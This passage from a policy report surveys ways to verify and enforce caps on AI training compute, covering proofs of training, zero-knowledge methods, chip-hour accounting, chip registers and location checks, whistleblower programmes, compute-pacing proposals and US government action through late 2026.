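More frequent checkpoints reduce the compute needed for checking but take up much more storage. The verifier can also save compute by using quick tests to decide which stretches to recompute. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) developed several such tests for what it calls a proof of training data.

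The main test relies on memorisation. Just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The verifier samples the data declared for each stretch of training and checks whether the advantage appears at the checkpoint that follows it. With a sample of 1 percent of the data, the new tests use about 1.3 percent of the original training compute.

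Choi and colleagues also derive the seed from a hash of the dataset, combined with a short random number. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in the dataset changes the whole training run. They do this to stop a developer from working backwards from a finished model to an innocuous dataset that would have produced it.

In one experiment that resembles a hidden chain, they joined two separate training runs of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and presented the result as one run, so the declared record left out the final model's early history. At the join, the weights changed by an abnormally large amount, and the model showed no sign of having memorised the data it had supposedly seen before. A verifier could use either sign to decide which stretch to recompute. Made-up checkpoints between the two runs failed the memorisation test.

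Additional training on undeclared data is harder to find. The memorisation test cannot reveal it, because the verifier does not know which texts to test. When Choi and colleagues added 5 percent of a different kind of data to one stretch, recomputation detected the change, but a developer could still add a modest amount in a few stretches without being caught. This gap matters little for a cap, because adding half as much data again in 1 percent of the stretches raises the run's total compute by only 0.5 percent.

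Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap because the seed must come from the full dataset before training begins, but the model produces much of the data as it trains. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit saw the same difficulty in having developers commit to their data in advance. As reinforcement learning takes up more of the training compute, these methods can verify less of a run.

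The experiments were also very small. Training the GPT-2 model took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 150,000 times less than a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Choi and colleagues also tested memorisation on published models with up to a billion parameters. They found that it became clearer as models grew, but was weaker near the end of training. They present their tests as an opening proposal for other researchers to attack, and do not prove that the tests are secure.

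### When identical training gives different results

Another problem with recomputation is that the same training can give slightly different weights on different chips. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of additions matters. If a computer keeps three digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 comes to 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) comes to 1.01. Different models of chip divide up the work differently, so they add numbers in different orders. The rounding differences start tiny but grow over many training steps.

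A verifier with different chips therefore has to accept a result that is only close to the declared one. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) notes that researchers have used this tolerance to forge proofs of learning, and presents a way to make the results match exactly.

The trainer calculates in a more precise number format than it needs, such as 64 bits, and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the model. This removes most of the differences between chips' results, but two results may still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if one chip calculates 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded whenever a number is close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

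With this method, Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip. They trained a 23-million-parameter image model from scratch and fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 numbers per training step.

In this scheme, the auditor repeats the whole training run, and both parties store hashes of their checkpoints. If the final weights differ, they compare hashes at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of the half where the disagreement began, and so on. With a checkpoint at each of the 1.2 million steps Meta scheduled for Llama 3.1 405B, they would find the first differing step in about 21 comparisons. A judge would then need to recompute only that step. Repeating whole runs takes too much compute for routine enforcement of a cap, but a verifier could use the same rounding records to check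 randomly chosen stretches of a run exactly.

In an unoptimised prototype, the method slowed training by 20 to 40 percent and auditing by 30 to 70 percent. The rounding records for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step. The slowdown could be greater on modern AI chips, which are much slower in 64-bit arithmetic than in the formats normally used for training. Srivastava and colleagues had also not adapted the method to training across many chips, which any run near a cap would require.

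A verifier could avoid most of this by using the same type of chip as the developer, with software that fixes the order of additions. Shavit suggests a trusted cluster for each chip type. The verifier would need more hardware, but this seems more practical than 64-bit training for a large run.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it trained a model as declared and stayed under a cap, while keeping its data, weights and design secret. The verifier would not need to see the transcript or own a large cluster.

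The difficulty has been the amount of computation these proofs require. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that takes 22 minutes to prove one training step of a small image model on 16 images. Their own method, which requires a trusted auditor, took 6 seconds for the same task. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a different design could make such proofs practical. They cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000, and estimate that their own design would add 2 to 10 percent.

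The saving comes from proving only random samples of the work:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. The auditor picks data at random, and the developer proves that it carried out one full training step on them from the declared weights.
3. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Separate devices record hashes of the traffic between machines, so that the developer cannot invent a run that never happened.
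4. The auditor challenges the developer on random steps. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and proves that a random selection of the numbers is correct and matches the published hashes.

If 1 percent of the numbers in a result are wrong, a sample of 4,605 has about a 10^(−20) chance of missing all of them. Checking a sample takes much less compute than proving every multiplication.

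For a compute cap, the most useful part is a running total in the proofs. If F(t) is the total FLOP after step t, each proof establishes that

F(t) = F(t − 1) + FLOP of step t, and F(t) ≤ the declared limit

The developer can't produce a valid proof for a step that would take the total over the limit.

As described, however, the first proof fixes the starting weights but does not show where they came from. A developer could declare the final weights of an earlier run as its starting point and restart the compute count at zero. A cap would need to combine the proof with Shavit's rule about seeds, or require a continued run to include the compute total from the previous run's proof.

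Most of the estimated cost comes from fixing the order of calculations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this added 1.6 to 8.2 percent to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Calculating the hashes would add another 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Together, the two would add $2 million to $10 million to a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, which they assume costs about $100 million. Storing the weights from the last 100 steps of such a run would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a cluster large enough to train that model.

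Nobody has built the full system, so these are estimates. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years and list thirteen open problems. They consider the riskiest to be producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has done. If they can't produce one, they will have to redesign the protocol. One common way of dividing a model among chips would also have much higher overhead until someone writes special software for it.

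The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, though the paper describes all three as possible extensions. Without these extensions, the method could not verify many current models or the pooled runs that most need checking.

| Method | Estimated or measured cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1.3% of training compute, plus any recomputation | 1 billion parameters |
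| Exact replication (Srivastava and colleagues) | 20–40% more training time, plus a full repeat by the auditor | 117 million parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 2–10% of training cost (estimate) | Full system not built |

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Even a perfect proof that one run stayed under the cap does not rule out another run that the developer never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, therefore separates checking declared work from searching for undeclared work. The verifier must establish that known data centres ran only the declared work, and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A developer that wants to cheat will evade whichever check is weakest, so strong proofs for declared runs do little to prevent cheating if the verifier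 neglects the other checks.

A verifier can look for undeclared runs by inspecting chips at random, as in Shavit's scheme, or by accounting for all the chip-hours in a data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the second method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the entries to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a prohibited run.

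How exact the accounts must be depends on the cap. At the speed Meta achieved, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 H100-hours:

| H100s in the data centre | Period | Total chip-hours | Share needed for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 days | 7.2 million | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | 1 year | 88 million | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 1 year | 876 million | 0.08% |

To rule out a slow run of this size in the largest data centre, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of a year's chip-hours. Ordinary downtime makes this very hard. Meta reported more than 90 percent useful training time for Llama, so an honest developer might have to explain several percent of its hours. The verifier could use power draw to confirm that chips were idle, but the estimates discussed in the last section are too rough to verify such a small share of the hours. By contrast, a run of 10^27 FLOP would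 take 79 percent of the largest data centre's annual capacity, so the verifier could detect it even with rough accounts.

A register can also misstate how long a declared job should have taken. If a developer claims 100,000 chip-hours for work that needs only 60,000, it can use the other 40,000 for something else. The verifier therefore needs to know how fast a given job can run on a given cluster. Baker and colleagues list working this out as an open research problem, along with detecting declared code or data designed to mislead a partial recomputation.

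Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. At Meta's speed, 2,000 H100s running for two months perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The methods Baker and colleagues propose therefore suit a cap of 10^25 FLOP or more much better than one of 10^24. They note that checking smaller activities would take more precise methods and more intrusion into small clusters.

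### Checking declared inference

In many data centres, much of the declared work will be inference, and the verifier needs a way to confirm that the chips were not training instead.

The developer could register a hash of the model's weights and the software that runs it, then record the input, output and any random seed for each answer. The verifier regenerates a random sample of the answers on a trusted cluster with the registered weights. If the outputs match, the recorded answers came from that model, and the verifier can estimate how many operations they took.

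The sample can be small. If the verifier repeats 10,000 randomly chosen answers, it has a 90 percent chance of finding a false one even if only about 1 in 4,300 is false. For a service that gives billions of answers, repeating 10,000 would take almost no extra compute.

Rounding differences affect inference as well as training, because a tiny change in a probability can occasionally change which word the model produces. Fixing the order of calculations should help with this too. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that their method could also make repeated text generation match. Baker and colleagues describe options for making inference reproducible and for storing the records securely, since users' questions may be private.

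Even if every sampled answer is correct, the verifier must check that the answers account for the time the chips spent. Chips often use only a small part of their arithmetic capacity when they generate text, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Even a full set of genuine answers may therefore leave the chips with capacity for many more FLOP. The verifier would have to show that other limits, such as restricted links between groups of chips, prevented the developer from using this spare capacity for training.

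Reproducible answers may also be part of a training run. In reinforcement learning, a model with fixed weights can generate attempts at one site while the developer calculates the update at another. A verifier that repeated the attempts would find that they matched the registered weights exactly and, in a run like INTELLECT-2, might classify most of the compute as inference. To apply a cap that counts this work, the verifier also has to know how the developer used the outputs. It could look for a series of registered models that differ by small updates, and require a transcript of how the developer produced each one from the last.

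### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart conclude that, given strong political support and physical access to data centres, countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to start very soon. But they find that most of the methods they review still need years of research and development. They think it is difficult to verify that known chips are not being used for a large training run. Repeating part of the declared work requires a data centre that rival countries both trust, which they call "a tall order". Better low-communication training means inspectors may also have to monitor relatively small sites.

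The two findings are compatible because access can replace some of the missing technology. If inspectors can enter a data centre, count the chips and watch them with cameras, they depend less on secure firmware. But governments would have to accept much more intrusion than with a finished zero-knowledge system.

Estimates of how soon secure hardware could be ready differ widely. Scher and Thiergart think that in less than two years engineers could design and test one type of monitoring device that owners would fit to existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate six to ten years for chips designed to be secure enough for international verification, including the time to make and install them. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice between adding a device and replacing the chip. Both estimates are for equipment that does not exist, and the longer one comes from researchers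 who favour an alternative.

Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about verification and describe six largely independent ways to do it. Three use technology: security features built into chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but warn that a determined country could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. RAND had not put the paper through formal peer review.

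Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, because they need no new equipment. Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Both methods might work well against a long chain or a run pooled across several companies, where many employees would see that the work continued from earlier weights. They might work less well against a run of 10^24 FLOP on rented chips, which might involve only a small, loyal team.

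## Limiting hardware or total compute instead of single runs

A regulator could limit a developer's hardware or the total compute it uses for training and research, instead of tracing weights from run to run.

### Registering clusters

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps single training runs and also requires owners to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Executive Order 14110 required reports only on clusters above 10^20 operations per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, so its threshold was roughly 6,000 times higher.

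This rule works well against chaining on a single unregistered cluster, because splitting the work into runs does not make the cluster faster. At Meta's speed per chip, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, compared with the two years given earlier.

Few developers would wait that long. To estimate how long they might, Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

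Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of chip performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and investment. A run that started later, with better chips, better methods and more money, would outperform a run longer than T. At recent growth rates, T is about 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that under the treaty these rates would fall to 6, 50 and 3 percent a year, which raises T to 740 days. The treaty would thus make slow runs more worthwhile, but 16 H100s would still perform only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 740 days.

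Registering clusters is much less effective against pooling compute across many small sites. By Rahman's estimates, such pooling would be cheap for a run of 10^24 FLOP but very expensive for one of 10^26 FLOP.

### A memory limit

Rahman suggests changing the treaty to make pooling harder. Every cluster threshold so far measures only speed, but memory determines how large a model a site can train. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which makes them useful to someone who wants to stay below a speed limit. Rahman would require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 GB).

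By Rahman's figures, training needs about 14 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site at the memory limit could hold a model of about 91 billion parameters. Under the speed limit alone, it could hold 240 billion. To train a larger model, a developer would have to split each copy among several sites, which would have to exchange intermediate results during every training step. Rahman estimates that the memory limit would require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about 50 percent, from $31 million to about $46 million.

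The extra sites may matter more than the extra money. A company that can afford $31 million can often afford $46 million, but each extra site is another place where somebody could notice the project. The memory limit also does little to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The best model size for that much compute is about 91 billion parameters, and the cheapest arrangement for that target in Rahman's estimates already fits within the limit.

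The limit would exempt ordinary workstations with four to eight chips and standard servers with 640 GB. Rahman's paper contradicts this proposal in one passage, where only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register. A threshold that high would hardly change anything.

### Chip registers and on-chip controls

A chip register records who owns each chip, and owners must report when they buy, sell or scrap one. Rahman considers it especially useful against pooling, which wastes compute and so needs more chips than an ordinary run. The register has to count an owner's chips across all sites, or it would miss the small clusters that a cluster rule misses. It doesn't show what the chips are doing, so it can restrict chaining only if it leads to monitoring of large owners or to a limit on how many chips they may hold.

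Engineers have proposed building some enforcement into the chips themselves:

| Control | How it would work | Effect on chaining | Effect on pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply | None | Helps inspectors find scattered sites |
| Time-limited licence | The chip stops working unless an authority renews its licence | Only if the authority checks how owners use their chips | Disables chips whose owners avoid the register |
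| Link limit | The chip can exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of chips | None, because successive runs can use the same group | Blocks ordinary data parallelism between groups, but probably not low-communication training |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A signal can travel at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds of being contacted is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down its location. Rahman thinks that checking a large enough share of chips would rule out pooled training, since inspectors could find the sites and would be alerted if many chips stopped replying. This seems too optimistic, because a chip's location does not reveal what it computes, and small clusters have many lawful uses.

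Link limits face a similar difficulty. Rahman says they would block the communication that DiLoCo needs, but his estimates assume connections of only 100 megabits per second, which a limit on fast links would not affect. He calculates that cutting each site's connection to 30 megabits per second would make a run of 10^25 FLOP almost four times as expensive, and cutting it to 10 would make it about 90 times as expensive. The average American household downloads at 310 megabits per second, so enforcing such low limits through internet providers would affect almost everybody. Reinforcement learning weakens link limits further, because developers can spread it across sites more easily than pre-training.

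In May 2026, Rahman wrote that no current hardware had the controls he discussed, and that they could not be added later to chips without suitable firmware. A developer could therefore keep using older chips for years, or combine them with newer ones that inspectors can track.

At the end of November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The software can track chips' locations for U.S. government audits. Software on a customer's machines probably gives weaker assurance than a control built into the chip, but it can cover some chips already in use.

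The Chip Security Act would make some form of chip tracking compulsory. As introduced in 2025, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The later version that Eastland describes would allow either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it. The bill aims to stop smuggling to China, so it covers exported chips, but a cap would also need records of chips that stay in the United States.

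### Gaps in the records

Any register of chips would start out incomplete. Reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to a Senate sponsor's office cited in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At $25,000 per H100, the price Rahman assumes, $100 million would buy about 4,000 chips. At Meta's speed per chip, they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a week.

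Investigations can also be slow. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major NVIDIA customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents investigated it for suspected smuggling for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Action took this long even against a prominent company, so a register that depends on owners' reports would need to be checked against sales records and through visits to data centres.

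### Whistleblowers and inspections

Rahman rated six measures against pooled training by how well they would work if governments adopted them, and by the burden on people who have nothing to do with it:

| Measure | Against non-state developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
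| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He recommends the first four and rejects the other two. The ratings are his own judgements, not test results, and the rating for chip registers depends on location checks that most chips cannot yet perform.

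Large pooled runs are especially vulnerable to whistleblowers, because hundreds of sites need many people to buy, install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report the project. The memory limit would increase the number of sites and therefore the number of potential whistleblowers.

The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial misconduct 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer the same share to people who report illegal chip exports, and sent it to the House. According to Mangalorean, the bill would require the Commerce Department to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Rahman wants a similar programme for people who report unauthorised training. He rates the effectiveness of such programmes against states as low because one country's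 programme cannot easily reach people who work for another government.

Rahman cites nuclear arms control as a precedent for inspections. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Finding one site in a pooled run could provide evidence about the others. But inspectors should visit suspected sites at the same time, because methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let the other sites keep training if one drops out. Rahman doesn't expect any single measure to stop a determined state, and relies on several together.

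### The research a per-run cap leaves untouched

All these measures help to enforce a limit on training, but training the final model is only part of AI development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on all their research compute with what they spent on the final runs behind released models:

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs |
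|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. A per-run cap doesn't limit how much of this work a company can do, and the company can redirect to it the money it would have spent on its largest runs.

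The shares are uncertain. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they went public, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. Their estimate for one of MiniMax's video models ranges from $5 million to $51 million. The figures also measure spending, not FLOP. Researchers tend to use chips less efficiently in experiments than in final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. Even so, three companies in two countries, with very different budgets, show the same pattern.

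Some of this work, such as generating synthetic data, also contributes directly to a model's abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and developers have since come to rely more on such work. A limit on all research compute covers such work without requiring a regulator to decide which model each operation belongs to.

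### Limiting the share spent on capabilities

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a way to check how much of its compute a company spends on making AI more capable. A government or an agreement among companies could then limit that share. The method has four steps:

1. The company logs every computing job, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and the person or customer responsible. For research jobs it also records the code and datasets, and for inference it records the model and whether the output later feeds into training.
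2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, sorts the jobs into categories and estimates how much of its capacity was idle.
3. It publishes the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
4. An independent auditor checks the results.

Dean and Larsen illustrate this with invented numbers. Without pacing, a company spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities, including 2 percent on customer requests that later become training material. With pacing, it spends 20 percent on capabilities, and the share for serving customers rises from about a fifth to 51 percent.

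They count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. This includes algorithm experiments, data preparation, training, and internal inference that supports any of these. Every run in a chain would count, and so would every part of a pooled run and the attempts a model generates in reinforcement learning. A developer therefore gains nothing by chaining or pooling runs inside a company that the rule covers.

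Limiting the share of compute a company uses for research does not limit the size of a model, though. A company with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year at Meta's speed, and 20 percent of that would be enough for six models like Llama 3.1 405B, or for a single much larger model. The permitted amount also grows whenever the company buys more chips. If its compute grew four- to fivefold a year, as frontier training compute has, a cut from 66 to 20 percent would set its research compute back by nine or ten months. Growth would then resume at the old rate unless the government lowered the share again.

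### What a 6 percent error would mean

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even then. If this means 6 percent of all the compute a company uses, the audits could confirm a fall from 66 to 20 percent. But for the company with 100,000 H100s, 6 percent is about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP a year, twice the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B and 76 times a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Total-compute audits could therefore slow a company's research without ruling out a particular prohibited run.

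One of the checks is for the company to publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects that it classified as unrelated to capabilities, picking them at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in this category actually went to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project. If the true figure were 2 percent, the chance would be about 45 percent. The auditor would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capabilities research.

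Dean and Larsen worry most that companies will misclassify research or use compute outside their accounts. The second could defeat the limit through pooling if a partner outside the scheme did part of the training. They propose that companies state explicitly that they do neither. Companies would first include these statements in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or other documents with real penalties for false statements. Those penalties would give executives a reason to check their own companies carefully.

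### Four options for pacing American companies

Dean and Larsen also contributed to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project published in August. By "pacing", they mean controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the U.S. government to support international work towards this. The proposals start with what the government could do alone:

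| Option | Example | Effect on chaining and pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | Stops both |
| Minimum shares for other uses | 70% for serving customers and 25% for openly published safety research | Leaves 5% of compute for both |
| Limit on which models may automate AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Neither |
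| Limit on risk, judged by outside assessors | Less than 1% existential risk a month | Depends on the assessment |

Lifland and colleagues would start with the simplest option, then choose either the second or the third while working towards the last. They believe the government could require pacing immediately, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

The second option is closest to a limit on total compute. Companies would have to publish almost all the code and results from that 25 percent, to avoid arguments about what counts as safety research. A company would then gain little advantage by using that share to make its own models more capable, although its competitors could use whatever it discovered. The government would also measure the models' abilities and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reported in November that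 OpenAI has suggested its own measure, the falling perplexity of its models in pre-training.

The fourth option addresses risk most directly, but nobody has an established way to measure risk. A risk limit of 1 percent a month would add up to about 11 percent a year if a company reached it every month. Lifland and colleagues consider this option the best if governments carry it out well, but also the most vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. They spent most of a week working out the four options and call them all tentative.

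Others would wait for clearer evidence of danger. The Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, would set thresholds for automated AI research and have companies shift compute and staff to other work only if they passed them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They prefer measures that do little harm if the risks never appear and that do not create an agency others could misuse.

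A common objection to limiting compute is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Each step in capability also takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up a large share of compute slows progress less than one might expect. The article therefore concludes that the United States would probably lose only part of its lead by limiting compute. This estimate depends heavily on how much Chinese companies gain from American models, which outsiders cannot measure directly.

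Companies that agreed on pacing among themselves would also face legal problems. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American antitrust law could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. The law firm suggests involving the government and possibly changing the law. A mandatory limit would not depend on a deal between competitors.

### Who bears the burden

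Limits on hardware affect more people than limits on a few large companies do. A cluster at the treaty's registration limit costs about $800,000 under Rahman's assumptions, so today registration would mostly affect companies, universities and research institutes. But performance per dollar has been growing about 1.37-fold a year. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about $170,000 in five years, and many more owners would have to register.

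A 2024 Tom's Hardware article, *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*, summarises a paper that supported hardware regulation but warned that it could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and let powerful groups use government control of compute for their own ends. The paper also noted that some dangerous specialised models need little compute, so hardware limits would not stop them.

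A total-compute limit for frontier companies doesn't affect owners of small amounts of hardware, but it can involve the companies' customer data. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, companies would log every use of a model and keep transcripts unless the customer's agreement forbids storing them. Auditors would need strict rules about what they could see.

Research categories are also harder to define than hardware. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities research crisply. For example, researchers who develop a better way to detect errors in a model's reasoning could use it to monitor the model for dangerous behaviour or to train a stronger one. Under the proposal, this work counts towards the limit because it has some effect on capabilities. That makes cheating harder but also discourages useful safety research. A cap on FLOP avoids this problem because it doesn't depend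 on what the research is for.

### More assurance, fewer secrets

Governments that tried to agree on limits with a rival would also have to agree on inspections. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online publication on defence and security, draws a lesson from the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

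The article applies this to an agreement under which the United States and China must declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, inspectors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The same information could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading company organises its research. If the inspected country withholds these details, the other country remains uncertain and critics there demand more access.

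This problem is worse for technologies with many lawful uses. A missile silo is easy to recognise, while a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI data centre is large and visible, but the same chips can serve customers, researchers and the military.

Optimists reply that better technology, such as satellites and remote sensors, lets countries check more while intruding less. War on the Rocks accepts this but adds that better analysis also reveals more from harmless-looking data. An analyst might learn how often a company experiments from a series of compliance reports, especially by combining them with power use and hiring records. A country also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from data that a rival stores today.

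Supporters of verification want to prove narrow claims and reveal nothing else. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of proving that a set of chips is running only inference, not training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that parties can verify the amount and allocation of compute today or in the near future. War on the Rocks calls a similar aim "filterability", meaning that the system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what left the site. It considers this unproven against another state.

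Narrow proofs protect secrets best when the rule needs little information. A chip count reveals less than a record of how a company divides its research. Dean and Larsen's fortnightly figures would show competitors and foreign governments how much a company was investing in new capabilities, even if the auditor kept every underlying record secret. That may be acceptable for companies under one government, but rival governments would probably find it much harder to accept. A rule that treats chaining and pooling fairly therefore requires companies to give up some secrecy, because inspectors must see either where the weights came from or where the compute went.

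### Government action since October 2026

The United States has acted mainly on exports. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Kasanmascheff writes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for certain shipments to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries including China. The rule restricts access to computing power regardless of what a customer trains, so splitting a run does not avoid the restriction. It sets no similar limit on American developers.

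Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead authors, published a revised outline. Lau and colleagues say the outline adds disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Those audits could provide some of the records that pacing would need, but the bill as they describe it sets no limit on compute.

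Two other bills go much further. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a commentary by Heffernan that is hostile to both, describes a September bill that would pause every AI system trained with 10^25 or more operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until a new federal department had issued safety rules, so developers could not continue a chain from any model already above the threshold. The other bill would halt the construction and upgrading of large AI data centres, which would limit hardware growth without counting runs. Heffernan wrote in November that the first bill had not had a hearing or a vote.

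Local restrictions have had more success. In the November elections, voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm links the wider political pressure to public concern about energy and the environment. Such measures may slow the growth of computing power in some places, but developers can build elsewhere.

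The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance, so a joint limit on chips or compute still seems far off.
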